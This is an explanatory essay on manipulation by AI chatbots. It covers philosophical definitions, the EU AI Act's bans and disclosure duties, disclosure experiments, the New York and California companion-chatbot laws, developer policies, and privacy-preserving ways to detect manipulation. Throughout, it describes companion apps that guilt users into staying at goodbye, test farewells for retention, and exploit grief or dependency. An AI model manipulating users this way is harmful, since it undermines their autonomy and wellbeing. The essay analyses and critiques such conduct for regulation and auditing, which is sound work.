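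But the plea hides nothing either, which is a problem for the account of manipulation as hidden influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this objection with guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure, all of which are hard to miss. A defender could reply that the user sees the plea but not the purpose behind it, such as keeping people in the app to sell subscriptions. Some versions of the account require only a hidden intention. But then an app could avoid counting as manipulative by announcing on its first screen that it will try to stop users from leaving.

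In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) defines manipulation, without requiring secrecy, as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can also fall short, by dwelling on something that matters little to the choice. On this account, a warning that makes someone afraid of a melanoma is acceptable because fear suits the danger. A chatbot's plea that makes a user feel guilty for saying goodbye is manipulative unless the chatbot really can be hurt, because guilt doesn't suit a goodbye that hurts nobody.

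That matches most people's judgement of the two messages, but some cases are harder. A user might stay even though they know the guilt is silly, in which case the plea hasn't fooled them. In a 2025 theory that the encyclopedia describes, Noggle treats this as another kind of mistake, acting against one's better judgement. It is still an open question whether all manipulative pressure works that way.

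Chatbots raise a further problem for the 1996 version, under which influence is manipulative if the influencer is trying to produce a state that the influencer regards as faulty. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, classes this version as centred on the influencer. A language model may have no view about which emotions are fitting, and so may not meet this definition. Other philosophers use an objective standard, which a chatbot can violate without believing anything.

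Michael Klenk's account fits software more easily. Klenk says a manipulator influences people without regard to whether the method reveals a reason for them to do what the manipulator wants. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk calls this indifference because the earlier term, carelessness, suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan closely. If an app tests a hundred farewells and keeps whichever holds people longest, nothing in that process checks whether the farewell gives anyone a reason to stay. The plea is therefore manipulative, even though it is made openly and no employee wrote it.

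By the same reasoning, the dermatologist's warning could count as manipulative if a clinic's software chose its exact words from a hundred drafts only because they filled the most appointments. But the patient would still read the same true sentence and have the same good reason to act on it, so calling the message manipulative seems wrong. Klenk's account is probably better suited to judging the system that chose the message.

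| Account | The open plea | The true warning | What a sentiment score could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Manipulative only if its purpose is hidden | Not manipulative | Nothing about what the user notices |
| Faulty mental states | Manipulative if guilt doesn't suit the situation | Not manipulative | Which emotion the message expresses, but not whether it is fitting |
| Indifference to reasons | Manipulative if chosen only because it works | Depends on how it was chosen | Across many messages, whether the emotion varies with the facts |

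The last entry is the most promising use of sentiment analysis here. Suppose the clinic's software writes to thousands of patients whose chance of having cancer ranges from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 3. If its messages score equally high for fear at both ends of that range, the fear in them isn't proportionate to the risk. The auditor couldn't detect this from a single message, and would need the patients' risk figures as well as the scores.

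Autonomy may not explain everything that is wrong with manipulation. The encyclopedia describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into staying away supports a choice she made for herself, yet an honest way would still have been better. Sarah Buss goes further and argues that manipulation usually leaves people able to choose, and that much of it, as in courtship, is harmless or even valuable. Defenders of autonomy can reply that people who choose on false information or under pressure have less control over their lives, even if nobody has taken the choice away. A third view, drawn from Kant, is that manipulation is wrong because it treats a person as a device to operate, which fits an app that tests farewells on its users fairly well.

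### What the EU bans

The European Union's AI Act, its main law on AI, settles some of these questions by decree. Article 5(1)(a) bans certain AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places the system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
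2. The system uses one of these techniques.
3. The technique is meant to distort people's behaviour substantially, or has that effect. It must make them appreciably less able to reach an informed decision, so that they choose something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The second condition covers both hidden influence and techniques that people notice but can't resist, so an open plea could qualify. The ban doesn't require intent, which means it can cover a system that learned these techniques in training. It doesn't apply if the behaviour is incidental and the provider has taken appropriate precautions, which gives companies a reason to test for manipulation before release.

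The fourth condition narrows the ban considerably. One of the Commission's examples of harm is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, which could lead to suicidal behaviour. A companion app whose humanlike design only makes people use it more is not banned, provided it avoids other manipulative practices and isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. The extra minute or so that users stayed after a manipulative goodbye in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment clearly falls short of that standard. A similar goodbye every night for a year might meet it, since the Commission also considers cumulative effects, duration and the vulnerability of the people affected.

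Unlike most of the philosophical accounts, the law requires harm. The Commission's examples of permitted systems include a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Susser and colleagues would presumably object if users didn't know about the techniques, even if the result were healthy. The guidelines list autonomy among the things the ban protects, but a company that undermines it without causing harm doesn't break this rule.

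A second ban, in Article 5(1)(b), protects people who are easier to exploit because of their age, a disability or their social or economic circumstances. Like the first, it applies only where there is distorted behaviour and significant harm. As an example involving children, the Commission describes a chatbot that simulates human emotional responses and fosters an unhealthy attachment. Grief and loneliness are not listed vulnerabilities, so an app that exploits a widow's grief would have to fall under the first ban to be prohibited. The Commission says that the first ban can cover other weaknesses if the technique is purposefully manipulative.

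The Commission accepts that lawful persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, as long as it is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to judge for themselves. The dermatologist wouldn't break either ban. A company that does risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

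### Is sentiment analysis emotion recognition?

The Act also restricts emotion recognition systems, but these usually don't include sentiment analysis tools that detect manipulation from text alone. Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, meaning data about physical or behavioural characteristics such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. The Commission states that inferring emotion from the content of a written text doesn't use biometric data, but inferring it from the rhythm of someone's typing does.

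| What the software analyses | Emotion recognition under the Act? |
|---|---|
| The words a user types | No |
| How the user types them | Yes |
| The user's tone of voice or facial expression | Yes |
| The words a chatbot writes | No |
| A chatbot's synthetic voice or animated face | Apparently not, because the emotion isn't a real person's |

The last row is inferred from the definition, which concerns the emotions of "natural persons". If that inference is right, an auditor can score everything a companion app says and shows without running an emotion recognition system. It is less clear how the definition applies when software transcribes speech and scores only the words, because that case falls between the Commission's examples.

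The Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre may not use voice analysis to track whether its employees are angry, but this ban doesn't stop it from tracking angry customers. The exception is narrow and doesn't cover software that looks for burnout among staff, even though an employer might call that a health measure. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that a company also can't escape the Act's emotion recognition rules by calling anger an "attitude".

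Because the ban is limited to biometric data, it prohibits an employer from inferring workers' frustration from their faces but apparently not from their emails. This is odd, since the emails may reveal more. Data protection and employment law still apply in both cases. The limit is also a matter of interpretation, because the ban refers only to AI systems that "infer emotions" and never mentions biometric data. The Commission interprets it as limited to such data for consistency with the rest of the Act, but a court could disagree.

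Outside work and education, emotion recognition counts as high-risk, which brings extra obligations. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed those obligations. It also added two bans on sexual images. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, reports that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force.

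| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on emotion recognition at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is analysing them | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for other emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |

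The last date comes from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Until then, a shop that reads its customers' faces must tell them, but it doesn't have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements.

### What companies must disclose

Article 50 contains the disclosure duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that providers must design interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with AI no later than the first interaction. The duty covers companion apps. It doesn't apply where a reasonably observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI, though a provider whose product is likely to reach children or elderly people must take their needs into account.

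The Commission's view is that AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking or negotiating, should also disclose whom they are acting for. That would help someone haggling with a friendly agent without realising that it works for the seller.

Other kinds of AI influence need no such notice. If a charity worker has a language model draft an appeal that plays on guilt, then checks it and sends it, the donor is dealing with a person, so Article 50(1) doesn't apply. A separate duty covers AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, but not if a person reviews the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Article 50(1) also doesn't cover recommender systems, which can fill a feed with frightening posts.

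The disclosure duty also doesn't limit what the AI may do once it has identified itself. The law firm Paul, Weiss makes this point about all of Article 50. A companion app can display "You are talking to an AI" above the plea "I exist solely for you" and satisfy the disclosure rule, although the Commission stresses that this doesn't make the app lawful under the rest of the Act. Companies also have less detailed guidance on these duties. Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, points out that the EU's new code of practice on AI-generated content doesn't cover chatbot disclosure or notices about emotion recognition.

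### Does disclosure reduce the effect?

The Commission hopes that disclosure will help people decide how far to trust an AI system and avoid relying on it too much. There is little experimental evidence that a label alone does this. In a 2025 study, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an AI had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although about 95 percent of the people who saw one believed it.

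In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment with British adults, a label also had no measurable effect, but showing people the chatbot's instructions halved its influence. The label is the disclosure that the EU requires. Disclosing a motive isn't reliably effective either. In Greubel and colleagues' experiment, people followed a chatbot's investment advice just as readily when they knew that it came from a bank with a financial interest. Perhaps people find an instruction to hide a goal more alarming than a conflict of interest, which they expect from a bank.

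A smaller effect isn't always better, however, because suspicion can also lead people to reject sound arguments. A more useful test would give people both honest and manipulative messages and check whether disclosure helps them resist only the manipulative ones.

How much disclosure can achieve also depends on what makes manipulation wrong. If it is wrong because it is secret, a clear notice solves the problem, even if the AI still changes people's opinions just as much. If it is wrong because it makes people feel guilty when they have no reason to, a notice helps only if it relieves the guilt. Telling users of a companion app that it is software may not do that, because they already know.

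### New York and California

Two American states have laws specifically for companion chatbots. New York's has applied since 5 November 2025. Operators must tell users that they aren't communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours while it continues. They must also have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

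California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to tell users that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. If the operator knows a user is a minor, the app must also suggest a break at least every three hours. Operators must publish their procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

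Neither law, as enacted, bans chatbots from manipulating users who say goodbye. An early version of the California bill would have made operators take steps against unpredictable rewards, which can encourage compulsive use, but legislators removed that requirement. The reminders interrupt long sessions, but they would come too late in most of the conversations De Freitas and colleagues studied, where the chatbot pressured users in a single reply as they were leaving.

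Early enforcement against companion apps has relied on older laws. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million, partly because it lacked a valid legal basis for processing users' data and had no effective age checks. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain, among other things, how they make money from users' engagement with companion chatbots. The orders were part of an inquiry and did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing, but the answers could provide evidence about design and motive that outside audits can't.

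### Developers' own rules

Some AI developers have published standards stricter than the law. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, rules out influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses a person's reason. It allows appeals to emotion only when they are accurate and relevant, which is close to Noggle's test. For example, Claude may appeal to someone's fear when warning them about melanoma, but it may not beg them to stay in a conversation. The constitution also treats reluctance to disclose an influence as a warning sign, which is consistent with the hidden influence account.

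Developers also publish risk frameworks for much larger harms. These describe the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category in its framework and left it to its usage policies and rules for model behaviour. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework, with a threshold for models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and cause severe harm on a large scale. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies signing its safety chapter must assess.

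A rule that emotional appeals be accurate and relevant is hard for outsiders to enforce, because compliance depends on facts that may not appear in the wording. They can at least test for the clearest violations, such as a model that claims to suffer when a user logs off. A framework threshold is even harder to check, since a companion app could put mild pressure on millions of people without ever showing the exceptional ability the threshold describes.

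### The privacy cost of detection

Emotion scores are as useful to a manipulator as to a regulator. *Online Manipulation* (2019), also by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, describes journalists' discovery that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless". A companion app that scores its users' messages for despair could use the result to offer a helpline or a subscription. Under the European Commission's guidelines on banned practices, openly analysing customers' emotions to support them better is lawful persuasion, while secretly inferring when they are most likely to accept a higher price is manipulation.

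The simplest way to protect users' privacy is to score only the chatbot's messages. A detector can find "I exist solely for you" without reading anything the user wrote. It will make more mistakes, because the same sentence means something different after a goodbye than in a story the user requested. The chatbot's replies also often repeat private details. Still, a company could score the chatbot's messages first and look at the user's messages only where a reply seems suspicious.

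Running the detector on the user's phone keeps the conversation there. The drawback is that a regulator then learns nothing about how common manipulation is. A method called randomised response can help. Each phone secretly flips a coin. On heads, it reports truthfully whether the detector flagged anything that week, and on tails it flips again and reports "yes" or "no" at random. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is true, but the overall rate is easy to recover:

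share of phones with a flag = 2 × (share reporting "yes") - 0.5

If 25.5 percent of phones report "yes", the true share is about 1 percent. Protecting privacy this way makes the estimate less precise. The standard error is about 0.9 percentage points with 10,000 phones, almost as large as the estimate itself, and falls to 0.09 with a million. The estimate would still include the detector's false alarms.

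Consent is probably a safeguard for a tool that people install themselves, but it is a weaker one when a companion app asks for it. A chatbot that says "Let me read your feelings so I can be there for you" may obtain the user's agreement through the same kind of manipulation that the detector is supposed to catch, and many ethicists hold that manipulated consent isn't valid. The request should come from outside the conversation, in neutral words, and refusing it shouldn't make the chatbot respond less warmly. Even then, one person's consent doesn't cover the friends and relatives they talk about.

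The law only partly limits how companies can reuse the scores. Text-only analysis falls outside the AI Act's definition of emotion recognition, so the high-risk rules and the duty to notify people don't apply on that ground. The bans on harmful manipulation and exploitation still apply, as does data protection law. A company that monitors its chats for safety could reduce the temptation to reuse the scores by deleting them after a few days and keeping them away from the staff and software that handle sales. Outsiders could not verify this unless someone independent could inspect the system.

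Independent audits with invented users avoid most of these problems because they involve no real person's conversations. They should come first, and real conversations should be monitored only for what the audits can't cover. The main weakness of these audits is that a scripted user who sends a few messages has no history for the app to exploit. Auditors can partly fix this by giving the user a history. For example, they could invent a widow, have her mention the date her husband died, keep the account open for several months and see what the app sends her on the anniversary.
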